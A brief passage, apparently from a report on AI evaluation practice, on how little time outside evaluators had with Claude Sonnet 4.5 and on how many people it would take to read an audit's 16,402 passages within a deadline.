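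Time is also a constraint. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two people could read the audit's 16,402 passages in 20 working days, but finishing in a five-day week would take seven people.
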